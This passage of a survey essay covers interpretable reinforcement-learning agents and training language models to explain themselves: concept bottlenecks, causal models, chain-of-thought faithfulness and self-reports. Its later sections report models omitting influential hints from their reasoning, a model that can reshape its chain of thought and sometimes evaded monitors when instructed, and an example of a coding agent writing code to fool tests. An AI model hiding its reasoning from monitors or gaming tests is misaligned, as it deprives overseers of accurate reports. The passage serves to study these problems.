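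Other researchers require the reward function to be simple from the start. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) have a language model write candidate reward functions as code and repeatedly improve those that best fit an expert's behaviour. They report that agents trained on the resulting code perform well in simulated robotics and on phone tasks. An engineer can read the code and work out what it implies for a new situation, though the theorems about equivalent rewards still apply.

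*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) explains language models' choices using only a handful of adjustable numbers. The models read about someone who has baked a cake and wants an opinion on it, then choose one of eight remarks to make. From these choices, the researchers estimate how much weight a model gives to being informative, being kind and being seen to balance the two. When a prompt told the models to be kind or to be informative, the weights moved as expected. On choices not used for fitting, the average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. Random weights are a weak baseline, and because the researchers picked the three aims in advance, the method could not have found a fourth. Still, the explanation is short and was tested on new choices that could have contradicted it.

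A reward function can pass both tests even if the agent does not use it to choose actions. Inverse reinforcement learning would probably recover a small penalty for each step from the Sokoban agent's behaviour. This penalty is simple and correctly predicts short routes in most new levels. Its predictions would fail in levels like those that Taufeeque and colleagues built, where the agent took the longer of two routes because its network does not compare their lengths.

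## Policies that decide by way of an explanation

The penalty per step inferred for the Sokoban agent describes its behaviour but not its reasons. An engineer who designs the agent can avoid this by making it compute its action from quantities that a person can read. A drQ agent does this when it adds up its forecasts for each part of the reward, whereas a belief map records what an agent expects without influencing its choice. The same idea works with quantities that aren't rewards, such as how much damage a base will suffer or whether a door is open.

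### Forecasts that determine the choice

Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, built agents that first predict what will happen after each action and then work out the action's value from those predictions alone. The designer names the quantities to predict, such as how much a lander will use its engines or whether it will land safely. One network forecasts the total of each quantity from now on, with later amounts discounted in the same way as later rewards. A second network, C, combines the list of forecasts F into a Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest one:

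Q(s, a) = C(F(s, a))

Reward decomposition is the special case in which the forecasts are of reward components and C simply adds them up.

Training is circular, because the forecasts are about the agent's own future actions, which depend on the forecasts. If f is the list of named quantities observed on the latest step, and a⁺ is again the action with the highest Q-value in the next state, the updates are:

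F(s, a) moves towards f + γF(s′, a⁺)

C(F(s, a)) moves towards r + γQ(s′, a⁺)

The last update changes only C, so training on the reward cannot turn a forecast of engine use into a forecast of something else. Lin and colleagues prove that a tabular version of the algorithm learns the best policy and nearly exact forecasts, provided that the named quantities carry enough information and its targets stay fixed for long enough between changes.

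An explanation of why the agent preferred one action to another starts from the differences between the two actions' forecasts. If C is a weighted sum, each forecast's contribution to the preference is its difference times its weight. A more complicated C has no fixed weights, so Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients. This method moves gradually from the rejected action's forecasts to the chosen action's and averages how steeply the Q-value changes with each forecast along the way.

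For example, a car might forecast its progress and its chance of avoiding a crash, and C might multiply the two:

| Forecast | Swerve | Straight | Difference | Average slope | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 8 | 10 | −2 | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| Chance of avoiding a crash | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 9 | +4.5 |
| Q-value | 8 | 5 | +3 | | +3 |

The slope for progress is the chance of avoiding a crash, which rises from 0.5 to 1 along the way, averaging 0.75. The contributions always add up to the difference between the Q-values, which is what Lin and colleagues mean by a sound explanation. How they divide that difference is partly a convention, since changing progress first and safety second would give contributions of −1 and +4. For long lists, Lin and colleagues keep only a minimal sufficient explanation.

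They tested the design in Lunar Lander, cartpole and Tug of War, a game they made inside the strategy game StarCraft II. In Tug of War, two players buy buildings that send soldiers down a top or a bottom lane, and the first to destroy an enemy base wins. The only reward is 1 for winning, so reward decomposition wouldn't work here because there would be no separate rewards to compare. One agent forecast 17 quantities, mostly the damage each type of soldier would do to each base, and another forecast 131.

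Lin and colleagues trained each agent ten times and compared it with an ordinary deep Q-network and with a network of the same shape that had no named forecasts to learn. In Lunar Lander and cartpole, the final scores were statistically indistinguishable. In Tug of War, the agent with 17 forecasts won nearly 100 per cent of its games against a fixed opponent, and its results varied less than those of the ordinary agents. The network of the same shape, with 17 unnamed numbers in its middle layer, never learned to play, probably because such a narrow layer is hard to use without guidance about what to put in it. Simulations confirmed that the forecasts' errors were small by the end of training.

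Some explanations exposed faults in the agents. In cartpole, an agent whose cart was near the right-hand edge pushed left, mainly because of the edge. When Lin and colleagues gave it the mirror-image situation, it pushed left again, towards the nearer edge, and the explanation was about the pole's angle. The agent had not learned how dangerous the left-hand edge was. In Tug of War, an agent facing an unfamiliar opponent bought only one building when it could have afforded a proper defence, and it lost its bottom base. The forecasts correctly showed that a larger purchase would protect the base, but C gave more weight to the damage the agent expected to do in the top lane. The agent had probably never lost to such an attack in training.

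It is harder to tell why C weighed the two lanes that way, because C is a neural network with several layers. A person can see its inputs and how much each one counted in a given comparison, but not the general rule. The designer also has to choose the forecasts well. If the agent forecast only the reward itself, it could still learn well, but its explanations would be uninformative.

Lin and colleagues did not test whether their comparisons help people. Contrast does not always help people understand a whole policy. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) compared complete explanations of a policy with contrastive ones, which referred to a policy people already knew. The complete explanations generally worked better when they were no longer than the contrastive ones, and no worse when they were longer.

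### Naming what the agent sees

A forecast of a crash doesn't show whether the car noticed a crate or a cyclist. A concept bottleneck makes the agent put names to what it sees before it acts. One part of the policy, g, turns the raw input into concepts that a person has chosen, and another part, h, picks the action from the concepts alone:

π(s) = h(g(s))

In DoorKey, a small grid game played from images, the 12 concepts include which way the agent is facing and whether the door is open.

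The agent learns g from labelled examples, and labelling them takes the most effort. An earlier method needed the correct concepts for every state the agent visited in training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) labels far fewer states. It works in rounds, because an untrained agent never reaches the situations that a skilled one sees. In each round, it keeps only a random sample of states, since neighbouring frames are almost identical. It then trains several versions of g and labels the states on which they disagree most.

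The table gives each agent's reward as a share of what an agent earns when it receives the true concepts:

| Task | Labelled states | Labelled states, earlier method | Reward | Reward with GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole from images | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 6% |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 83% |
| Dynamic Obstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 22% |
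| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 13% |

The choice of which states to label matters. In cartpole, the best of three simpler ways to use the same 500 labels earned only 36 per cent of the top reward. Except in the last column, the labels came from the games' own code or memory, so those results assume a human labeller who never makes a mistake. GPT-4o did reasonably well only in the two grid games. It had trouble with speeds, which require comparing several frames, and with positions that can take hundreds of values.

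Ye and colleagues also checked that the concepts drive the action. When they corrupted the concepts at random, the reward fell, and it recovered as they restored the true values one concept at a time. In DoorKey, correcting only the concept for whether the door was open changed the agent's action. An engineer can test a single decision the same way, by changing "crate ahead" to "no crate" and seeing whether the car still swerves.

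A concept may still carry hidden information. If g learns from both labels and reward, as in the earlier method, it could give "door open" a value of 0.91 when the key is on the left and 0.93 when the key is on the right. A person would read both values as "open", while h could use the difference to find the key. Ye and colleagues keep g fixed while h learns from the reward, so the reward cannot create such signals. But h can still use any regular pattern in g's mistakes.

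In Pong, an agent with only 1,000 labelled states earned 99 per cent of the top reward, although 65 per cent of its concept values were wrong. Many of these errors were probably small, because a position one pixel out counts as wrong. But a high reward is no evidence that the concepts are right, so someone has to check them separately. Even with perfect concepts, h is still an ordinary neural network. The concepts show what the agent was responding to, but not what it expected its action to achieve.

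### Causal models of what actions do

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) built a separate model to explain the agent's actions without changing its policy. Before training, a person draws a graph of how actions affect the game. In their StarCraft II example, an arrow for the action "build supply depot" leads from the number of workers to the number of depots. Further arrows lead to the size of the army and then to the enemy units and buildings it destroys. As the agent trains, regressions estimate the size of each effect from stored steps.

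To answer "why build a supply depot?", the model follows the arrows from the action to the rewards and reports the first and last links. To answer "why not build barracks?", it works out the conditions that would have favoured barracks and compares them with the present ones. In the example, the agent had one supply depot, and barracks would have been favoured with three, so the explanation is that the agent built a depot because it needed more of them to reach its goal of destroying more units and buildings.

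The arrows describe the game, not the policy, so the explanation assumes that the agent is pursuing the outcome at the end of the graph. In CoinRun, an explanation based on such a graph would be that the agent jumps to reach the coin, which is wrong for the agent that ignored the coin.

Madumal and colleagues used the models to predict agents' actions, assuming that an agent takes the action with the largest effect. With the best of three kinds of regression, the predictions were right 94.7 per cent of the time in StarCraft, 74.2 per cent in a taxi task and 72.1 per cent in Lunar Lander. They were right 56.9 per cent of the time for a two-legged walker, whose continuous movements the method cannot represent properly.

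They also ran a study in which 120 people, in four equal groups, watched clips of the StarCraft agent and then predicted its next action eight times. A correct prediction earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so answering "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16. People who had seen causal explanations averaged 10.90, significantly more than those who had seen only which variables an action was likely to affect (8.97) and those who had seen no explanations (8.53). People who had seen a more detailed version of the causal explanations averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than either of those two groups. The explanations had no significant effect on trust.

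People tend to look further ahead when they explain an action. For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), researchers collected 240 explanations of StarCraft agents from 30 people. Most referred to a later action that the present one makes possible, as when an agent trains marines so that it can attack. The researchers therefore added a network that predicts the later action and a decision tree that imitates the policy. In a study of 90 people, the combined model did better than two alternatives.

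Later methods no longer need a person to draw the graph. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) describes a method that learns the graph's arrows from data and also handles continuous actions, although a person still has to supply the variables. The researchers used their causal model to train agents as well as to explain them.

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) replay a trained agent's games and estimate how changing one quantity, such as the number of barracks, affects each of the others while the rest stay the same. They no longer attach actions to the arrows of the resulting graph because, they argue, arrows with actions reveal only the obvious in a game with many units, for example that attacking units damage the enemy's base. They describe the graph as a stand-in for the agent's behaviour that does not recover its internal reasoning.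 Some arrows mostly reflect the rules of the game, since more barracks allow a player to produce more soldiers under any strategy.

In four games, CausalXRL correctly predicted between 86.0 and 91.4 per cent of the agents' actions, counting only steps where the graph included a cause for the action. Eight experienced players of strategy games correctly answered eight out of eight questions about what would happen next when they had the graph, and four out of eight when they had scores for the importance of each feature instead. The researchers call this evidence exploratory. One player thought that two arrows in the graph contradicted each other until the experimenter explained that they represented a trade-off.

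### Answers that sit beside the policy

In *Interpretable by Design*, Zakershahrak (2025) trained networks to answer questions about a grid world. Separate modules predict which squares the agent can reach in a given number of steps, how far away a goal is and which of two goals is better. Another module picks the action. All the modules share the network's early layers, but the action module does not use the other modules' answers.

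| Training | Accuracy on reachable squares | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Acting only | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Questions only | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Accuracy here means the overlap between the predicted and true sets of squares, where 1 is perfect. Learning to answer questions as well as to act therefore lowered the return by 0.07. Zakershahrak concludes that knowing the world and acting well require different internal representations. But the network in the second row may have a low return simply because it never learned from reward.

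Either way, a correct answer is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. A warehouse robot could answer correctly that it can reach the loading dock and then drive the other way. The answers can show what the network is able to predict about its surroundings, but training the network to give them requires correct answers to learn from. Zakershahrak calculated these from the rules of grid worlds where nothing happens by chance, which would be much harder for a car in traffic.

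### Trees and programs

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether there is an obstacle within 20 metres, and ends in an action. If the tree controls the agent, the results of the tests along the path are exactly what produced the action. A policy written as a short program has the same advantage. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) list several ways to obtain such policies. VIPER extracts a tree from a trained network, iterative bounding Markov decision processes produce a tree during training, and PIRL represents the policy as a program.

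An engineer who has extracted a tree from a network can let the tree choose the actions, or let the network choose them and use the tree to explain them. In the second case, the tree only approximates the network. Zhang and colleagues fitted trees to their four agents to compare them with CausalXRL. The trees matched 94.1 per cent of actions in cartpole, more than CausalXRL did, but only 80.3 per cent in the strategy game. Even in cartpole, the tree disagreed with the agent on about six of every 100 steps, and a person reading the tree cannot tell which ones.

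A good overall match can also hide a complete failure on the action someone wants explained. If a car swerves on 2 per cent of steps, a decision tree that never outputs a swerve could match it 98 per cent of the time. Veronese and colleagues fit logical rules to a policy's behaviour and measure the match separately for each type of action, which would expose this problem.

Trees and rules are readable only if their inputs are. A tree that tests the brightness of a single pixel explains very little, and Ye and colleagues point out that work on tree, logic and program policies assumes either a readable state or a policy specified in advance. Large trees can also be hard to follow. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* criticises one earlier tree-policy method for not testing with people whether its trees are easier to understand.

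### Choosing a design

| Design | What it can explain | Does it choose the action? | What to specify | Cost | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded self-predictions | What the agent expects from each action | Yes | Quantities to forecast | No clear loss of reward in three tasks | The combining network is opaque |
| Concept bottleneck | What the agent is responding to | Yes | Concepts and labelled examples | 300 to 5,000 labelled states in five games | Concepts are wrong or carry hidden information |
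| Causal model | How an action can lead to an outcome | Usually not | Variables, and sometimes the graph | No reward if the policy stays the same | It assumes the wrong goal or mispredicts the action |
| Query-specific modules | What the network can predict about its surroundings | No | Types of question and correct answers | Return of 0.82 instead of 0.89 | Answers may have no bearing on the action |
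| Tree or program in charge | The exact rule behind an action | Yes | Readable inputs | Reward, if a simple rule cannot match a network | It grows too large to follow |
| Tree fitted to a network | A rough summary of the policy | No | Readable inputs | No reward | It disagrees with the policy |

If a swerving car can't be retrained, the engineer can use only fitted trees and causal models to explain it, and should check how well they predict swerves in particular. If it can be retrained, the engineer could combine two designs, so that the car first names the objects around it and then uses those names to forecast crashes and arrivals. The car could still name only the objects on its list. If "puddle" were not on the list, the car could avoid a puddle only by labeling it as something else, such as a crate, and might then give the crate as its reason for swerving.

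## Training language-model agents to report their reasons

A car with a concept bottleneck can give only the reasons on its list. Ehsan and colleagues wanted game-playing agents to explain themselves in ordinary sentences. For *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), they asked people to play Frogger, an arcade game about getting a frog across a busy road, and to say why they made each move. They then trained a neural network on the transcripts to turn a game position and a move into a sentence explaining the move. When an agent played, the network produced the kind of reason a player would give, such as that the frog jumped left to avoid a truck.

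People rated these sentences more highly than randomly chosen ones. But the network, like the text generator Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, had learned how people talk, not how the agent chose its moves. It would produce the same sentence for a different agent that made the same move.

A language model uses the same network to act and to explain its actions. Its explanations could therefore draw on whatever produced the action, but ordinary training does little to make sure they do.

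### Reading the chain of thought

A language model's chain of thought often reads like a list of reasons. It has an advantage over a Frogger sentence because the model writes it before choosing an action, and the text is part of the input to that choice. If the model writes out the steps of a multi-step problem, an error in the third step will probably lead to a wrong answer.

A reward that depends only on the final answer does not require the model's written reasoning to be complete. If a model remembered the answer to a maths problem and wrote a derivation to match, it would earn no extra reward for saying that it had seen the problem before.

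In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's chain of thought leaves out something that influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and picked out the cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The hint had evidently caused the switch, so a complete account would have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but the result still suggests that a reason given in a chain of thought is worth testing, and that a reason's absence is very weak evidence that it had no influence.

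An incomplete chain of thought can still help people catch misbehaviour. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, although they accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that this kind of monitoring may not remain possible. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. It reports that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A smaller model that thinks for longer can also perform as well as a larger one while being easier to monitor, though this takes more computation. Reinforcement learning did not appear to reduce monitorability much at the time.

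In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated this lack of control as a reason for confidence in monitoring. Newer results are less reassuring, because GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released six months later, has much more control. OpenAI's tests asked models to modify their reasoning in specified ways, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

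OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, it sometimes succeeded. These were mostly adversarial tests, and Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The tests show that Astra can leave things out of its reasoning when told to, but not that it usually does. Even so, anyone using its chain of thought as an explanation has less reason to assume that it is complete.

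In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looked for causes by tracking how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at unwritten reasoning, as were models with certain changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could both increase models' control over what they write. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. The earlier study measured monitorability more directly, so the two findings do not strictly contradict each other.

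The release of Astra started a public dispute about model architecture. Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly before producing each token, so it can do more reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

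Rewarding or penalising the reasoning text during training can also make it less informative. OpenAI calls keeping the chain of thought monitorable a "core goal" of its research programme, and says it accidentally showed the reasoning of some recent models to graders, the models that score outputs during training. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined OpenAI's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

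### Learning from experiments on the model

Another approach is to leave the chain of thought alone and train the model to answer separate questions about itself, which requires correct answers to train on. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) got these answers by experimenting on the models. They asked three kinds of question.

One kind of question was about what text activates a particular direction in the model's internal activity. If the direction is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". Another kind was about the effect of replacing part of that activity. For example, while the model completes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers swap in activity recorded from "Rome is the capital of" and see whether the answer changes to Italy. The last kind followed the Anthropic study. The model saw a multiple-choice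 question with a hint and had to predict whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what.

The table shows how often two trained models and an untrained one gave exactly the right answer about Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters:

| What the model had to predict | Trained Qwen3-8B | Trained Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing internal activity | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
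| Effect of removing the hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted only 8.6 per cent of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that the answer changed for about half of them. Training corrected much of the omission that the Anthropic study found, at least when someone asked about the hint directly.

Li and colleagues take the gap between the first two columns as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. The results for internal directions suggest a slightly different reading. The advantage may come from representing text in a similar way, which a close relative does about as well as the model itself. When models described directions inside Llama-3.1-8B, a judge scored the descriptions out of 100. Llama-3.1-8B itself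 scored 76.2. Two close relatives, Llama-3-8B and an instruction-tuned version of the same model, scored 77.0 and 77.1, while Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. A much larger Llama model scored 63.9, or 74.1 after extra training to translate the smaller model's activity into its own format. Li and colleagues also found that similarity between models' representations predicts performance.

One possible explanation for the hint results is that the trained model, which is given the whole question, in effect answers it again without the hint and reports the result. A copy of Qwen3-8B has the same knowledge and makes the same mistakes as the original, so it would have an advantage over Llama even if it never examined its own reasoning. Its report could still be true, because if removing the hint changes the answer from A to B, the hint made a difference, however the model arrived at the report.

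Li and colleagues kept the original model fixed and trained a copy to explain it, so these explanations are also not quite self-reports. The copy has different weights after training and may give different answers from the original, and they did not train it to explain those answers.

### Reports that keep up with a changing model

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, studied what happens when the model's behaviour moves away from the behaviour it learned to explain. They first recorded how Qwen3-8B answered with and without a hint, and trained it on explanations of those answers. A penalty kept its behaviour close to the original:

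loss = error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour

Even with the penalty, at least one of the two answers changed for about a fifth of the questions. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, so the training label was that removing the hint would change its answer to B. If the trained model answers B either way, that label is no longer correct. The model would probably still repeat it, because training rewarded it for doing so.

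Instead, the explanations mostly followed the new behaviour. They matched the model's own current answers about 88 per cent of the time, but the original model's answers only 78.5 per cent. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when the model judged whether people in Reddit stories had behaved badly, and when it decided whether to refuse requests from users in different roles, such as a novelist. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations and the model gave one of the two, it gave the one that fitted the new behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints, 82 per cent for the stories and 63 per cent for refusals.

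To check whether the new behaviour was just easier to explain, the researchers trained a second copy of the original Qwen3-8B to explain the first trained model's behaviour. The copy was right 78.5 per cent of the time, about 10 percentage points below the first model's accuracy in explaining itself.

Guo and colleagues suspect that the model learns to produce explanations with some of the same computation that produces its answers. They replaced its internal activity at many points, one at a time, and measured the effect on both. Replacements that strongly affected the answer tended to affect the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation is expected because both depend on the same question and hint, but it was only 0.527 in a model trained without the penalty, whose explanations fitted the original behaviour better than its own.

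It is less clear when the effect occurs. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues kept updating the labels so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong at random. The explanations followed the model's behaviour when at least 70 per cent of the labels agreed with it, but got much worse at 60 per cent or below. In another experiment, they used labels from Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's on only 53 per cent of examples. Given the first experiment's results, labels this poor should not have worked. Yet the explanations still followed Qwen's behaviour better than Llama's, although their accuracy fell from 88 to 69 per cent. Llama's labels may do less harm because its mistakes are less random, but the researchers acknowledge that their account is incomplete, and one of their other tests produced evidence against it.

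The effect could save developers a lot of work, because further training often changes a model's behaviour in unintended ways. Guo and colleagues mixed explanation training with other data, including warm, empathetic conversations of a kind known to make models more sycophantic. The model's explanations shifted along with its behaviour, without new labels. They also taught the model to answer nonsense questions that no model could have known about beforehand, but gave it no explanations of the answers. It explained its answers correctly 90.5 per cent of the time, while a model that had not been taught them could predict them only at chance level.

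The training needs examples in which the model's behaviour varies. A model that refuses nearly every harmful request, whoever seems to be asking, can learn to write "my answer would not change" every time and be right. Each model in these experiments also learned to answer only one kind of question about one kind of cue. Nobody knows whether the explanations would remain accurate if a model learned to deceive people.

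### Training rules and behaviour to agree

The methods so far need someone to run experiments and write down the correct explanations. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, use the agreement between a model's explanation and its behaviour as the reward. Training has four steps:

1. Ask the model how it handles a certain kind of request, such as requests that invoke stereotypes, and sample a rule from it.
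2. Give it a request of that kind separately and sample a response. The model does not see the rule when it responds, or the response when it states the rule.
3. Score how well the rule predicts the response.
4. Use a policy-gradient method to make high-scoring rules more likely, high-scoring responses more likely, or both.

The fourth step allows two very different remedies for the same mismatch. If the model claims to refuse requests that invoke stereotypes but complies with one, training can relax the rule or teach the model to refuse. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the balance:

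total loss = λ × behaviour loss + (1 − λ) × explanation loss

Training changes only the rules when λ = 0 and only the behaviour when λ = 1. To train the rules, Pres and colleagues sample several candidates and compare each with the same reference response. Candidates that score above the group's average become more likely. Training the behaviour works the same way, except that several responses are compared with one rule.

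They first tried this with imaginary coins, where no judge was needed. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to write sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. It also learned to state the probability for half the coins. For the rest, its training included only sequences, so it had to work out the probability from its own behaviour.

The score for a stated probability p is the average log-probability it gives to the model's flips, where h and t are the numbers of heads and tails:

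score = (h log p + t log(1 − p)) / (h + t)

If the model writes 70 heads and 30 tails for a coin, stating a probability of 0.7 for heads scores −0.61, compared with −0.69 for 0.5 and −0.76 for 0.9. The score is therefore highest when the stated probability matches the proportion of heads the model produces. Pres and colleagues trained the explanations on 40 of the 50 coins without stated probabilities and kept the other ten for testing.

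They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 if every stated probability is right and 0 if the model does no better than stating the average for every coin. On the ten test coins, R² against the model's own flips rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A comparison model that had learned the true probabilities of all 90 other coins reached 0.62. So for coins it had not been trained on, learning from its own behaviour worked about as well as learning from the true probabilities. But ten coins is a small test, and the reports were still rough. Against the true probabilities, R² was 0.63, which for coins spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9 means a typical error of about 0.15, so a coin that should land heads 60 per cent of the time might be reported as 45 or 75 per cent.

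In the second experiment, the same kind of model described when it would refuse requests. Pres and colleagues sorted requests from an existing dataset into ten categories, such as hate speech and personal data, and used eight of the categories for training. For each category, the model had to state in two or three sentences what it would not write, what it would write and under what conditions.

Because no formula can score such a rule, the researchers used eight judges, each the original Llama model with different instructions. Four favoured an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and four opposed one. Each judged whether the response followed the rule, and the average of their verdicts was the reward. The judges should all give the same verdict when a rule is precise but disagree when it is vague.

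Without such precautions, the model could be consistent too easily. It tended to give "be safe" as its principle for every category, which is hard to contradict and predicts very little. A model could also be consistent by claiming to refuse every request and then refusing them all. Pres and colleagues therefore asked for specific conditions and, when training behaviour, added a reward for engaging with requests that the rule did not forbid.

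They tested the rules by giving them to another model, Gemini, which acted as an auditor. It wrote new requests that the model should refuse or accept if its rule was accurate. They also counted failures on HarmBench, a standard test in which a model should refuse harmful requests:

| What training changed | Refused when the rule implied refusal | HarmBench failures | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
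| Nothing | 36% | 15.0% | 1% or 3% |
| Rules only | 92% | Smaller reduction than in the other two versions | 3% |
| Both | 91% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Behaviour only | 62% | 0.5% | 10% |

The paper implies two different starting figures for harmless requests. The two main results, the rise from 36 to 92 per cent and the fall from 15.0 to 0.5 per cent, come from different training runs. No single model achieved both, although training on rules and behaviour together came fairly close.

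A weakness of the auditor's test is that its requests depend on the rule. If a model's rule forbids only extreme requests, the auditor will write extreme requests, which the model probably refused already. A second test avoids this by using the same 400 borderline requests for every model. Gemini predicted whether the model would refuse each one, with and without seeing the rule. The reported figures imply that, with the rule, Gemini was right about 71 per cent of the time before training and 95 per cent after rules-only training. Without the rule, it was right about 73 per cent of the time in both cases. The trained rules therefore helped Gemini predict the model's behaviour, while the original rules made its predictions slightly less accurate.

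Behaviour-only training did not have this effect. It raised the auditor's accuracy without the rule to 78.5 per cent but left accuracy with the rule at about 72 per cent, probably because the rules were vague and the model learned a general caution that Gemini could predict better without seeing the rules.

The method worked less well on Qwen3-8B, which complied with almost everything. A vague rule and a specific one both fit a model that never refuses, so training could not favour the better one. Pres and colleagues recommend including requests on both sides of the line a rule is meant to draw. They also expect the method to miss rare behaviour, and they did not test it on requests designed to defeat the explanations.

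### What earns the reward

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a company policy that gives an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. The original model writes the policy, although its rule for such requests is not to describe its own inner workings. After rules-only training, the model still writes the policy, but its new rule for requests about human control over AI is not to explain how to hack credit card systems, commit suicide or cause physical harm.

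This rule correctly predicts that the model will comply, so it earns a high reward. A developer could even learn from it that the model has no real limit on requests for an AI to take control. But it doesn't explain why the model wrote the policy. The rule became accurate by forbidding things that have nothing to do with the request, and a similar rule would fit almost any request the model accepts.

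The judges were told to reject any rule that was not relevant to the request, yet all eight accepted this one, perhaps because it opens by naming the right kind of request. Giving them opposing ethical views did not help, since they were all the same model and could make the same mistake about relevance. They were also copies of the model being trained, so a bad rule that seemed reasonable to the model that wrote it may seem reasonable to them for the same reason. Pres and colleagues say that such small judges gave a noisy signal and that larger ones would probably help.

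Gemini provided a partial check, because it is a different model and its predictions could have turned out wrong. But this check tested only whether the rules predicted refusals, not whether they were relevant. The coin and hint experiments avoid this problem, since a program can count heads or compare two answers.

Training an agent to follow the rule it states can make that rule a false explanation of its past decisions. Suppose a hiring assistant says it ignores applicants' ages, but has been rejecting older ones. Training its explanations should make it report that it uses age. Training its behaviour should make it ignore age, which is better for future applicants and makes the stated rule true. But if someone rejected for their age last month asked the new model why, they would get a false answer, because the old model made that decision. Anyone who trains behaviour this way needs to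 keep a copy of the old model to explain its past decisions.

The safety improvement may not depend much on the stated rules either. Pres and colleagues also trained a model using a judge that saw no rule and only decided whether it would endorse the response. That model did slightly better in the auditor's test than the one trained to follow its stated rules. Both kinds of training can make a model more cautious, whether or not it has learned to do what it claims. The researchers also warn that training for consistency may discourage strategies that work well but are hard to put into words, although they saw little loss of general ability in their tests.

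OpenAI has worked on another kind of self-report, which it calls a confession and which Joglekar, Chen and colleagues describe in *Training LLMs for honesty via confessions* (2025). Guo and colleagues group this work with other research on explaining models' behaviour, but admitting to an action is different from explaining it. If a coding agent confessed that it had written code to fool the tests, an engineer would know not to use the code but still would not know what goal the agent was pursuing.

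A report can also earn full reward while naming the wrong cause. Suppose a model refuses any request that contains the word "bomb", but states that it refuses requests for help with weapons. If every weapons request in training contains the word, and no harmless request does, the stated rule predicts every refusal, so Self-CTRL would not correct it. CoinRun had the same problem before anyone moved the coin. An engineer could test the rule by asking for a bath bomb recipe, then asking for help making a weapon in a request that doesn't contain the word "bomb". The model would refuse the first request and accept the second, contradicting its stated rule both times.

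Training a model to predict the effect of removing a hint comes closer to identifying a cause, because the correct report is determined by an experiment that changes only the hint. But this training covers only the causes that someone thought to remove. If the model chose B because B was the longest option, it could correctly report that removing the hint would not change its answer, and never mention length. Li and colleagues recommend checking trained reports against more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

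No one has yet tested any of these three methods on decisions an agent makes in the middle of a long task, such as deleting a file or contacting someone. Coins, multiple-choice questions and refusals are convenient to study because a researcher can change one thing and quickly repeat the test. To do the same for a deleted file, an engineer would have to restore the agent's whole situation from before the deletion, remove the suspected reason and see whether the agent still deletes the file.

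## Checking whether an explanation is true and useful

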